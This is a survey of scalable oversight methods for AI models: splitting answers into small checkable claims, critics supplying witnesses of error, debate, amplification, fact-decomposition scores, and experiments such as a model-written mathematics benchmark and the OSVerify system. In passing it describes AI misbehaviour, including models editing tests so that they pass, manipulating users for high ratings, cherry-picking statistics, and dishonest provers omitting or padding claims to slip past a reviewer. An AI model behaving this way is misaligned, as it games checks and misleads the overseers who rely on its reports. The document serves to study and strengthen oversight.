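# Overseeing AI models by checking small claims instead of whole answers

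## Why a person might check one claim instead of the whole answer

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI model when reviewers lack the time or expertise to check its answers in full. One family of methods reduces the reviewer's job to judging a single claim from the answer, such as one step of a proof or one total in a table. Rules set in advance determine what that verdict means for the whole answer.

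*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early treatment, was mostly about time. In its example, a detailed human evaluation is the real standard for whether a cleaning robot has cleaned a room, but people can supply only a few of those, so the robot has to learn from quicker signals, such as a person's quick answer to the question "is the room clean?" In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) emphasized expertise, because they were considering systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) add that oversight is hard because it must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

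By late 2026, some AI answers were far too long for anyone to read. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The written version is 60,000 pages long (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Computers checked the Lean files, so people didn't have to.

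Most work that people want from a model has no such checker. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and outputs, for each law on a list, whether the company broke it. An expert could check the output by reading the same pages, but that would take a lot of expert time for one training label.

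Other ways to review an answer take less work. The reviewer could rely on a measurable sign of quality, but *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) warns that a model trained hard on such a measure may learn to satisfy only the measure, for example by manipulating users into giving high ratings. A second model could do the reviewing, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the unverified alignment of overseeing models as a core research gap. Questioning the model helps more than one might expect. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant scored higher than the assistant did, and up to 36 percentage points higher than they did unaided. But each task had only four participants, and a free conversation gives the reviewer no rule for when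 to believe what comes out of it.

### What the verdict is for

A verdict on an answer can serve as a reward in training. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Nobody will have written down every requirement, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. If the agent does this and the reviewer rewards the paper without noticing, the agent learns to do it again. Similarly, in programming, models in slightly misconfigured training environments have already learned to edit the tests so that they always pass.

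A person's verdict can also decide whether to accept an answer in use. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a conference organizer who has a schedule from a language model and wants to know whether it contains a conflict. A guarantee that holds on average over many questions can be enough for training, as Li and colleagues say of an earlier protocol, but the organizer needs to know about this particular schedule.

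Verdicts can also measure a model's ability. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ranks models on mathematical questions that the models themselves write, and human reviewers rule only on specific allegations of error. The benchmark's designers can throw out any case that the reviewers fail to resolve, which the organizer cannot do.

These protocols are not yet routine practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using them in production.

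### Why refuting can be easier than confirming

Marro and colleagues compare the job of confirming that a 50-page proof is valid throughout with that of deciding, after somebody has alleged an error, whether one step follows from the step before it. If the proof has 1,000 steps and each takes five minutes to check, the first job takes about 83 hours and the second takes five minutes.

A proof is valid only if every step follows, so a critic who knows which step fails can refute the proof by pointing to it. Pointing to one good step in a 1,000-step proof settles very little, because any of the other 999 could still fail. Marro and colleagues use the word "witness" for an object that certifies an error and that a reader can check from a short excerpt of the answer. A counterexample to a lemma and a failing test for a program are both witnesses. In general, no excerpt of similar length certifies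 that a long proof is right.

Whether a person can check one short claim instead of the whole answer depends on the kind of claim the answer makes. To refute a conjecture about all whole numbers, a model only has to give one number that breaks it, so a correct answer may include a short demonstration. Such answers are fairly common. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Other claims have no short demonstration. Marro and colleagues give the examples of subjective evaluations and claims that something exists when the argument never constructs it.

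In the October release, errors were found faster than results were confirmed. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on the 372 problems and withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, and Leech and colleagues write that four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, readers using AI models reported problems in a human author's 940-page draft proof within hours, as Torres notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Somebody still has to confirm a reported problem, but that is less work than checking the whole proof.

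Even after a complete machine check, a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much text this involves for ten machine-checked results. The proofs total 20.6 megabytes, while the statements that need a human audit total 55.6 kilobytes.

All of these comparisons assume that somebody has already located the error. Finding it is a separate problem and can be much harder.

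### An audit report with one wrong total

Suppose a model writes a 300-page audit report concluding that a charity spent every grant as the donors required. The model is the prover, the party that gives an answer and defends it. The charity's treasurer must accept or reject the report, but she has an hour and no training in accountancy. She is the verifier, who decides whether a claim holds (papers on debate say "judge"). She is a bounded verifier because she lacks the time, attention and expertise to check the whole document.

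A second model, the critic, searches the report for errors. It finds a table on page 212 that lists five payments, of $12,400, $8,150, $3,900, $21,000 and $6,550, above a total of $62,000. Its objection is that the payments add up to $52,000. This is a local claim, a statement that the treasurer can judge from a short excerpt and a little context. She can add up the payments in the table herself with a calculator, so she does not need to trust the critic, which may earn a reward for every objection that succeeds.

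If the critic finds nothing, the treasurer learns less. The report may be right, but the critic may have been weak, or the error may be an omission, such as a grant that appears on none of the 300 pages. Marro and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their scheme, an answer counts as correct relative to a particular set of critics, a particular verifier and a budget.

### Accepting the false and rejecting the true

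The treasurer can make two kinds of mistake: accepting a false report or rejecting a true one. A protocol has soundness if the verifier accepts a false answer only with small probability, whatever the prover does. It has completeness if the verifier accepts a true answer, honestly defended, with high probability. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a treasurer could reject every report for perfect soundness or sign every report for perfect completeness.

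In the protocol that Guan and colleagues construct, an honest prover always convinces the verifier of a correct output, and a cheating prover convinces the verifier of an incorrect output at most a third of the time. If the verifier runs such a protocol ten times independently and accepts only when every run succeeds, the limit on cheating drops to 1 in 59,049.

The words "whatever the prover does" matter because even if a reviewer's spot-checks catch 95% of accidental slips, they may catch far fewer errors from a model that has learned, over many rounds of training, where the reviewer tends not to look.

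Much of the theory also assumes that the person never errs. It replaces her with a human-judgment oracle, which the protocol may consult only a few times and whose verdicts define what is correct. Zhang and colleagues instead let the person make mistakes while checking, so extra checks guard against false claims but also give a true claim more chances to be rejected. Their lower bound on the chance of accepting a true claim is a product over the rounds of review, and each round contributes the chance that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. Suppose the model always answers well, the treasurer gets each check right 98% of the time, and a single failed check means rejection. After 20 checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true report is down to about 67%.

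### Where the idea comes from

Both requirements come from the theory of interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). They contrast proofs that can be "written down in a book" with interactive proofs, which resemble a lecturer's explanation in class, where listeners ask questions at the crucial points. A prover with unlimited computing power answers a verifier with little computing time. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover and relies only on the randomness of her own coin tosses. In the paper's worked example, a prover with a false claim has to guess those tosses, and its chance of guessing n of them is 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>. Two 2018 proposals brought a similar division of labor to the training of AI models. In amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person answers a hard question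 by combining a model's answers to easier ones. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate*, two models argue against each other before a human judge. Marro and colleagues (2026) described people as "bounded verifiers" who rule on localized claims and don't certify that the whole answer is correct.

### The four working parts

The first of the four steps in a protocol of this kind is to split the answer into claims small enough to judge. The tables in the audit report are easy to split, but a sentence such as "the supplier's prices were reasonable" is harder because it may rest on dozens of comparisons that the report doesn't include.

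Then a critic or an opponent in a debate chooses the claim that the verifier will see, or the claim is drawn at random. The choice matters because the verifier may look at only one or two claims out of thousands. The verifier then judges the chosen claim. Marro and colleagues allow her three verdicts: upheld, rejected, or unresolved if she cannot settle the claim within her budget.

After checking a claim, the verifier still has to infer something about the whole answer. The treasurer now knows that the total on page 212 is too high by $10,000. This may be a typing error that affects nothing else, or the summary may have used the wrong total, which would mean the charity cannot account for $10,000 of its donors' money. Mathematicians faced the same question after the OpenAI release. Leech and colleagues report that by October 10, three proofs had failed and 14 others had needed repairs. A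 confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong as written. Whether the conclusion is also wrong depends on how much of the answer relies on the faulty claim, and the verifier can see this only if the answer was split in a way that shows it.

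## Splitting an answer into claims that can be judged separately

A decomposition starts from an answer and the material behind it, such as the audit report and the charity's invoices. Whoever splits the answer lists subclaims and attaches to each one the context that the verifier needs to judge it. An aggregation rule then turns the verdicts on the subclaims into a verdict on the answer. For example, the claim that the charity spent a $40,000 grant as the donor required could become three subclaims: the donor paid $40,000, the charity spent all of it on a well, and the grant agreement allowed this. The treasurer, as the verifier, gets the bank statements and the agreement, and the rule requires all three subclaims to hold.

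### Who does the splitting

In a proof or a calculation, the prover splits the answer by writing out its reasoning. Each step is a subclaim, and its context is the earlier steps it uses. Zhang and colleagues mention Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a method for turning an informal proof into formal subgoals that a proof assistant can check.

A checklist can come from the verifier instead. Before the model produces anything, the organizer with the conference schedule can write down the requirements that no speaker gives two talks at once and no room holds two at once. The model then cannot influence what the organizer checks. People can also split an answer after it is written. For *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, trained annotators split more than 1,000 political claims into yes-or-no questions, with help from a professional fact-checker's write-up.

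But splitting a hard answer takes some understanding of it, which the verifier may lack. In Li and colleagues' debate protocol, the model that defends the answer (the prover) also splits it. A prover defending a false answer could leave a doubtful payment out of every subclaim, or fold it into a vague one about "project costs." It could also pad the list with trivial subclaims. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) warns that these can easily inflate a score based on the share of subclaims that are true. If six out of ten subclaims are true, adding 30 true ones such as "the charity has a treasurer" raises the share from 60% to 90%.

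### Subquestions and amplification

In amplification, the person does the splitting, and she splits the question before anybody has an answer. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits again into construction, maintenance and the disruption to the city, and so on down the tree. Training then works as follows:

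1. The person receives a question and writes a subquestion, which the model answers. She reads the answer and writes the next subquestion. After a fixed number of these, she writes her own answer to the original question.
2. A second model learns from records of these sessions to imitate the person, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
3. The imitator takes the person's place and works through many more questions with the help of the first model.
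4. The first model learns to give the resulting answers directly, without the subquestions.

All four processes run at the same time. At first the model answers at random, so the person correctly answers only the questions she can manage without help. The model learns to answer those, so it can help her with slightly harder questions, and it then learns to answer these too.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find its position after 20 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 10, and then where an item starting there would be after 10 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of splitting per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions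 of correct answers. However, a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person, and the researchers acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real problems.

The finished model doesn't keep the tree of subquestions, and it may reach its answers in a completely different way. So a person who wants to review an answer has to split it again.

Amplification depends on an assumption that the research organization Ought studied. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks whether people can solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from individuals who don't know the big picture. In its thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy also has 100 assistants, the second layer has 10,000. The factored cognition hypothesis is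 that such a group could do work far beyond any one member. Reviewing an answer in pieces requires a weaker assumption, that people who see only one piece can judge it. Zhang and colleagues note that when Ought tried this with single steps of arguments, people's judgments varied widely.

### Atomic facts

Ordinary prose has no numbered steps, and one sentence often contains several statements. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split text into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information.

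Three systems of the time were asked for biographies of 183 people. A language model drafted the list of atomic facts for each biography, and human annotators revised it. Other annotators then looked up every fact in Wikipedia, which cost about $4 per biography. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

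The score gives every fact the same weight, so an invented murder conviction lowers it no more than a wrong birthday. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, does the same. The score also does not penalize omissions, and Min and colleagues point out that a model can raise its score by writing less.

Models now split answers into claims fairly well, at least when the passages are short. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, checked the splitting of 120 passages by hand and found faults in 11. Five subclaims differed slightly in meaning from the original, three passages needed further splitting, two subclaims contained a word such as "it" with nothing to refer to, and one subclaim was uninformative. Correcting these faults changed the scores by only 0.006 on average across the 120 passages.

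### Does splitting improve fact-checking?

Good subclaims do not guarantee a better verdict. Hu, Long and Wang note in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that some studies found gains from splitting claims while others found losses. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, looked for the reason using 399 rumors from Twitter. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. A model that judged each rumor whole scored 0.564. When it also received the subclaims, each with the correct verdict and its own evidence passages, it scored 0.627. When it received the same verdicts but all the evidence was repeated after every subclaim, it scored 0.587, not clearly better than judging the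 rumor whole.

The correct verdicts account for much of that gain. When Akhter and colleagues withheld them and kept the separate evidence, the score fell to 0.549, which was lower than without splitting. On a different collection of claims, where the model had neither verdicts nor separate evidence for the subclaims, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

How a claim is split also affects accuracy. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, had models check each claim against a fixed list of who, what, when, where, why and how. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. They then had the model compare the evidence it had extracted with the full claim, which raised accuracy to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where the fixed list had lowered accuracy, this second step recovered about half of the loss. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports a similar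 problem with claims about numbers, where subquestions about side issues led the model away from the point it was supposed to check.

Longer claims are also hard to judge as a whole. In *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), models judged whole statements about images, and their accuracy fell from 77.4% on statements with one atomic fact to 63.7% on statements with four or more. But judging each fact independently did worse than the other methods on statements with two or more facts.

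In all of these experiments, the verifier was a model, often a small one, that could read the whole claim. The treasurer, who cannot read the whole report, might gain more from splitting, since *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* cites evidence that splitting helps weaker verifiers more than stronger ones.

### Three conditions for a usable split

Judging the parts separately can determine whether the answer is correct only if the verifier can understand each part with the context supplied, the parts cover everything that matters, and together they imply the answer.

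Suppose the treasurer receives the subclaim "The remainder went back to the donor within 30 days," along with a page of bank transfers. She cannot tell which grant it refers to. If the page shows a prompt refund to another donor, she may well uphold a false claim. The splitter should have included the donor's name and the amount in the subclaim. Researchers call this step decontextualization. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), models produced worse atomic facts when they skipped it, and making it an explicit step worked better than asking a model to do it silently while splitting.

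Coverage can fail even when every sentence is true. Suppose the audit report summarizes the $40,000 grant like this: "The donor gave $40,000 for a well. The charity paid a drilling firm $40,000 in May. The firm finished the well in August." The treasurer checks all three sentences against the records and finds no error. But in September the firm refunded $15,000 because the well was shallower than agreed, and the charity spent the refund on office furniture. The summary leaves this out, so no subclaim drawn from it will mention the refund.

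*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) calls such claims half-truths. Its system infers what a claim is meant to suggest, then looks for omitted evidence that would change that impression. Adding the system to existing fact-checkers raised F1 on half-true claims by up to 16 points. Models can miss omissions even when they have the full source. In *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), open-source models tested on news previews that mislead by omission often failed to compare the preview with the full article. Tests that only measure how well a set of subclaims covers the original sentence, such as the one in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), cannot detect a fact that the sentence itself leaves out.

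The parts can also be true and complete without implying the answer. Suppose the report argues that the donor's agreement allows spending on staff, that the charity spent $9,000 of the grant on staff, and that the $9,000 was therefore allowed. In the agreement, "staff" means teachers at the village school, but in the payroll table it means everyone the charity employs, and the $9,000 paid a fundraiser at head office. A reviewer with the agreement would uphold the first claim, and a reviewer with the payroll table would uphold the second. To find the mistake, someone has to read both claims with their definitions of "staff".

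*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that combines facts about different people of that name as if they were one person. Wikipedia supports each fact, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%.

The order of events can mislead in a similar way. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model rewrite 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, keeping the same events but changing their order so that the story suggested false causes. They measured how well various methods could tell the accurate summaries from the rewritten ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore scored 50.5. The model behind it, GPT-4o mini, scored 64.2 when it judged the summaries whole, the best result of any existing method they tried.

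### From twelve verdicts to one

Suppose an answer has twelve subclaims and the verifier correctly finds that one is false. She rejects the answer if every subclaim must be true, but accepts it if only most must be. Under the second rule, she would accept the answer even with five false subclaims, since seven would still be true. FActScore would give the answer 91.7%, and she would have to decide whether that is high enough to accept.

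The right rule depends on what the subclaims are. In a proof, every step must hold. Li and colleagues give an example that suits a majority rule: a reader might accept a statistical assumption if most of the correct published papers in the field support it. If one of the twelve papers turns out to be wrong, the other eleven are still enough to justify the assumption. A majority rule would be a poor choice for the audit report, because a payment to the director's brother is a problem even if the other eleven payments are proper.

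Under the strict rule, one mistaken verdict is enough to reject a true answer, as with the treasurer's 20 checks. Under a majority rule, a few mistakes don't change the outcome if the vote is lopsided, but if exactly seven of the twelve subclaims hold, wrongly rejecting one of them does. Sensitivity is how easily a few errors overturn the conclusion. A report can also use both rules, for example by requiring every payment to be genuine but only most of the price comparisons to be favorable.

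The rule also has to cover subclaims that the verifier cannot settle. Akhter and colleagues compared two models that labeled subclaims as true, false or unverified. One was clearly less accurate but chose "unverified" more than twice as often. When each subclaim came with its own evidence, the two models' labels led to final verdicts that scored about the same (0.584 and 0.596), though results varied a lot between runs. They conclude that marking a subclaim unverified does less damage than labeling it wrongly. They had a language model combine the labels and did not compare fixed rules such as "all must hold."

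### Checking that the parts imply the whole

An answer can be wrong even when all the subclaims it was split into are true, so the step from subclaims to answer also needs checking. Li and colleagues build this check into their protocol. Before the debate starts, all parties agree on a simple procedure that takes the original claim, the proposed subclaims and a true-or-false value for each subclaim. If the values are correct, the procedure must either return the correct verdict on the original claim or reject the decomposition. People must be able to verify easily that correct values for an accepted decomposition lead to the correct verdict, so the procedure may reject a valid decomposition that is too hard to follow. The prover chooses the subclaims but cannot change the procedure during the debate.

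The treasurer can often make this check herself without knowing whether the subclaims are true, because she only has to judge whether the conclusion would follow if they were. In a formal proof, the proof assistant checks this automatically. In amplification, the person judges it each time she combines the model's answers. FActScore has no such step, so it missed the reordered stories.

The check is small only if the list is short, because the person has to see all the subclaims at once. Long answers therefore need several levels. If the splitter divides an answer into twelve parts, then does the same to each part for two more levels, there are 1,728 claims at the bottom. Somebody also has to confirm, for each of the 157 splits, that the twelve parts imply the claim above them. A critic should be able to challenge any split, as well as any claim at the bottom.

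To catch the two meanings of "staff," the treasurer would need to see both definitions, so the subclaims have to be passed up the tree with their context. The missing refund is harder to catch. Dey and Collomosse added a second check that compares the evidence with the full claim, but they acknowledge that it does not solve the problem of omitted context. Somebody has to bring in the refund from outside the report, either a critic with access to the charity's bank records or a treasurer using a checklist, written in advance, that includes checking whether any supplier returned money.

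## Reporting one specific error for a person to confirm

The simplest way to choose a claim for the verifier is to let a critic pick one that looks false and explain what is wrong with it. Sometimes a person can confirm the error with a simple drawing. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) re-examined 200 model-written solutions that mathematics experts had already labeled step by step. One solution was about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It claimed that every cut must then run all the way across, so the pieces are parallel strips. The experts had marked the solution as valid, but the claim is false. If a square is cut in half horizontally and only the lower half is then cut in two by a vertical line, no three pieces share a corner, yet the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square.

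This drawing is a witness that anyone can confirm with a pencil, without reading the rest of the solution or knowing what it was supposed to prove.

Marro and colleagues call a field "witness-admitting" if its wrong answers have witnesses. They acknowledge that only some fields fully meet this definition. Mathematics and programming come close. The audit report meets it only in part, because an excerpt can show the wrong total but not the missing refund. The definition requires only that a witness exists, but some false arguments may have a flaw that no critic can feasibly find.

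### What the verifier rules on

In the protocol of Marro and colleagues, the verifier receives the question, the answer and the witness, then upholds the objection, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. The theory assumes that the verifier never upholds an objection whose witness is invalid. Under this assumption, an upheld objection proves that the answer contains an error.

A critic can make three kinds of claim:

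- The answer is incorrect. The witness could be, for example, two statements that contradict each other.
- The question is ill-posed. For example, somebody asks whether the charity spent "this year's grants" properly, and the answer is yes for the calendar year but no for the financial year. The witness consists of the two readings.
- The answer is too obscure to check within the budget. The witness is a specific gap, such as a report that calls a supplier's prices reasonable and gives no other prices to compare them with.

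An answer is "critique-resilient" if the verifier upholds no claim that the answer is incorrect or obscure. Counting obscurity against the prover is sensible, since otherwise a prover could win by writing answers that nobody can check. But a correct answer can then lose because it is too terse for the verifier, even if a specialist could fill in the gap.

Under the rules, a reviewer must reject an objection if the answer is wrong for a different reason from the one the critic gave. For example, if a critic calls a proof circular, and the reviewer sees that it is not circular but leaves out a case, she must reject the objection even though the proof is faulty. She must also reject an objection that concerns only style or notation. If a critic makes several claims at once, one correct claim about a material error is enough for the objection to succeed. To discourage critics from listing every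 possible fault, the rules allow a reviewer to reject an objection that contains too many claims, though this never came up in the experiment.

### Checking the question first

Models write both the questions and the answers in this protocol, so the questions need checking too. If a question is faulty, a model may be marked wrong without having made a mistake. Human authors also write faulty questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a review in which specialists found errors in 21 of 56 problems from CritPt, a physics benchmark. They repaired 19 and discarded the other two.

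The protocol of Marro and colleagues therefore begins with a gate:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. All the other models look for faults in both, and a single upheld objection removes the question.
2. Another model, the prover, answers the question. If it gives up, it loses.
3. The model that wrote the question now acts as the critic. It either accepts the prover's answer or submits an objection with a witness.
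4. The two models may argue about the objection for up to five turns each. Every model not involved in the case then votes on it.
5. A unanimous vote stands. Otherwise a person reads the objection, the witness and the exchange, and makes the final ruling. If the person can't settle it, the case is dropped from the results.

In one case, a single dissenting vote among six model judges was enough to send the decision to a person. The prover had confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator, and it admitted the mistake when the critic pointed it out. Five judges upheld the critic's objection. The sixth, GPT-3.5, voted to reject it, even though its own written explanation called the objection valid.

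The rule works less well when the models share a mistake. If all six judges uphold a false objection, no person ever sees it.

### The experiment with eight models

Marro and colleagues ran the protocol with eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5, from 2022, to four of the strongest models at the end of 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352. The other seven models then answered each question, producing 2,464 answers.

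The gate removed almost a quarter of these. The four strongest models always managed to write an acceptable question within five attempts, while GPT-3.5 managed it in only 8 of the 44 areas. The rest of the process went as follows:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Planned answers | 2,464 |
| Question passed the gate | 1,897 |
| Prover gave an answer | 1,819 |
| Critic accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| Critic objected | 618 |
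| Model judges unanimously upheld the objection | 566 |
| Model judges unanimously rejected it | 10 |
| Objection went to a person | 44 |

(The last three numbers add up to 620 rather than 618, a small discrepancy in the published figures.)

A statistical model then turned wins and losses into ratings, much as in chess. It gives each prover b a strength β<sub>b</sub>. A question's difficulty is α<sub>a</sub> + δ, where α<sub>a</sub> describes the model a that wrote it and δ describes the individual question. The chance that the prover wins is 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), where x = β<sub>b</sub> − α<sub>a</sub> − δ, so a prover whose strength equals the question's difficulty has a one-half chance of winning.

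The ratings don't measure how good the critics were. The researchers considered a separate rating for skill at finding errors but could not estimate it, because an answer can survive either when the question is easy or when the critic misses an error, and the result looks the same in both cases.

The ranking of the models as provers resembled their ranking on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.85, 0.83 and 0.82 (1 would mean the same order). Much of this resemblance could come from the wide gap between the four strongest of the eight models and the other four. On AIME 2025, one of the competitions, the top four scored between 89% and 96%, and the rest scored 20% or less. A method that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each at random would reach an average correlation of about 0.76. A better sign is that the ratings predicted 92% of outcomes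 on questions left out of the fitting, compared with 65% for a simple baseline.

### How much the people contributed

The human reviewers all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and skip questions outside their competence. A second reviewer looked at rulings made with low confidence, and a third settled disagreements. The work took about 90 hours. Besides the 44 disputed answers, people ruled on 17 objections at the gate and 125 from preliminary runs and earlier attempts at writing questions, 186 in all. If the 90 hours cover all of them, each took almost half an hour on average. So the experiment doesn't show what somebody like the treasurer, with no training and an hour to spare, could do.

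People also decided only the 44 disputed answers, about 2% of the 1,897 cases. The study's most striking result is that weak models could take the people's place. When Marro and colleagues let each model make the final rulings, the rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.976 or higher. But even rather poor rulings on 2% of the cases would probably have left the rankings much the same.

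The direct comparison is better evidence. All eight models, including GPT-3.5, usually agreed with the human rulings on individual objections. This suggests that a verifier can judge an objection to an answer even if it could not have produced that answer. However, the judges had help from the prover. They were told to treat an objection as confirmed if the prover conceded or fixed the problem, and in the operator case the prover did concede. A model trained to win these disputes might not concede or fix problems as readily.

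Marro and colleagues also tested whether the models' critiques were right. Nobody had verified all the answers, so they relied on the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.4. It marked only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct but agreed with 95% of that model's critiques. For the other models, agreement ranged from 88% to 96%. The researchers conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

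The published numbers probably show only that when a critic alleged an error, it was usually right, at least according to GPT-5.4. Along with each agreement rate, the study gives an F1 score, which should fall if a critic misses errors. But if a test includes only critiques that allege an error, nothing in it can count as a miss, and an agreement rate of p always gives an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p). This formula reproduces the scores of all eight models to within about 0.001, so the test seems to have left out the errors that critics overlooked.

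Another test comes closer to measuring missed errors. It checks whether two surviving answers to the same question contradict each other, since at least one must then be wrong. GPT-5.4 found such a contradiction in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14.5% or more for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of the four strongest models. The result is encouraging, but the test can't detect an error that both answers share, or two faulty proofs of the same true statement.

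### Why a surviving answer can still be wrong

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 answers go through a protocol like this one, and 700 of them are right. Together, the critics and the verifier reject 72% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. That leaves 665 right answers and 84 wrong ones, so a remaining answer is right with probability 665/749, or about 0.89.

In general, let p be the share of answers that are right at the start, c the share of wrong answers that the protocol catches, and f the share of right answers that it rejects. The probability that a survivor is right is

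p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)].

The result depends heavily on p, the share of answers that are right at the start. If p is only 20%, as might happen with very hard problems, only about 46% of the answers that survive the same protocol are right. A user who knows only that an answer survived can't tell this case from the previous one.

Adding critics helps if they miss different errors. In the first example, a second critic with the same rates but independent mistakes would raise the probability from 0.89 to 0.96. If it missed exactly the same errors and made the same false objections, the probability would stay at 0.89.

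Critics often miss errors by accepting the prover's framing of the problem, such as its account of what a program should do, and checking the answer against that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which covers programming problems among other tasks, examined critics' written reviews and found this pattern in 85 to 100% of those that endorsed a wrong answer. Of the reviews that reached the right verdict, 95 to 100% worked the problem out from scratch. In the audit, a critic that assumes the report's list of grants is complete could check every table on it and never notice that a grant is missing, and ten critics starting from the same list would do no better.

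### Limiting how many good answers are lost

Catching more wrong answers usually means rejecting more right ones. The right balance depends on what the answers are for. In research on open problems, correct solutions are rare and valuable, but experts don't have time to read hundreds of bad ones. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of valid solutions a system may reject, then try to make it reject as many invalid ones as possible.

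Their system, OSVerify, gives the search for errors and the check on each alleged error to separate steps:

1. A model called the proposer splits a solution into two parts, then splits each part again. It looks for errors in the whole solution and in every part, always with the full text available.
2. A second model, the validator, looks at one alleged error at a time. It decides whether the error is substantial, minor or not real, and it repeats this judgment 16 times.
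3. Each alleged error gets a score, the share of judgments that call it substantial. The solution's score is the highest score of any of its alleged errors.
4. The system rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold. Everything else goes to a human expert.

Unlike the protocol of Marro and colleagues, OSVerify has a model judge the alleged errors and an expert review the solutions that pass. It tests whether it helps to separate finding errors from confirming them, but not how well people judge single errors.

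Nie and colleagues compared it with a simpler method, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times and the system rejects the solution if enough votes are negative. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. The last column uses a validator that the researchers trained for this job.

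| Test set | Valid and invalid solutions | Voting on whole solutions | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 50 and 58 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 37 and 163 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35 and 59 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, experts would read 46% fewer invalid solutions than with voting, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. More votes on whole solutions did not close the gap, because voting stopped improving well before 64 votes.

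Suppose only 5% of the solutions to some research problem are valid. At the FirstProof-Eval rates, with 5% of valid solutions lost, an expert would read about 14 solutions for each valid one if the system used voting, and about nine if it used OSVerify. That is a useful reduction, but most of the solutions she read would still be wrong.

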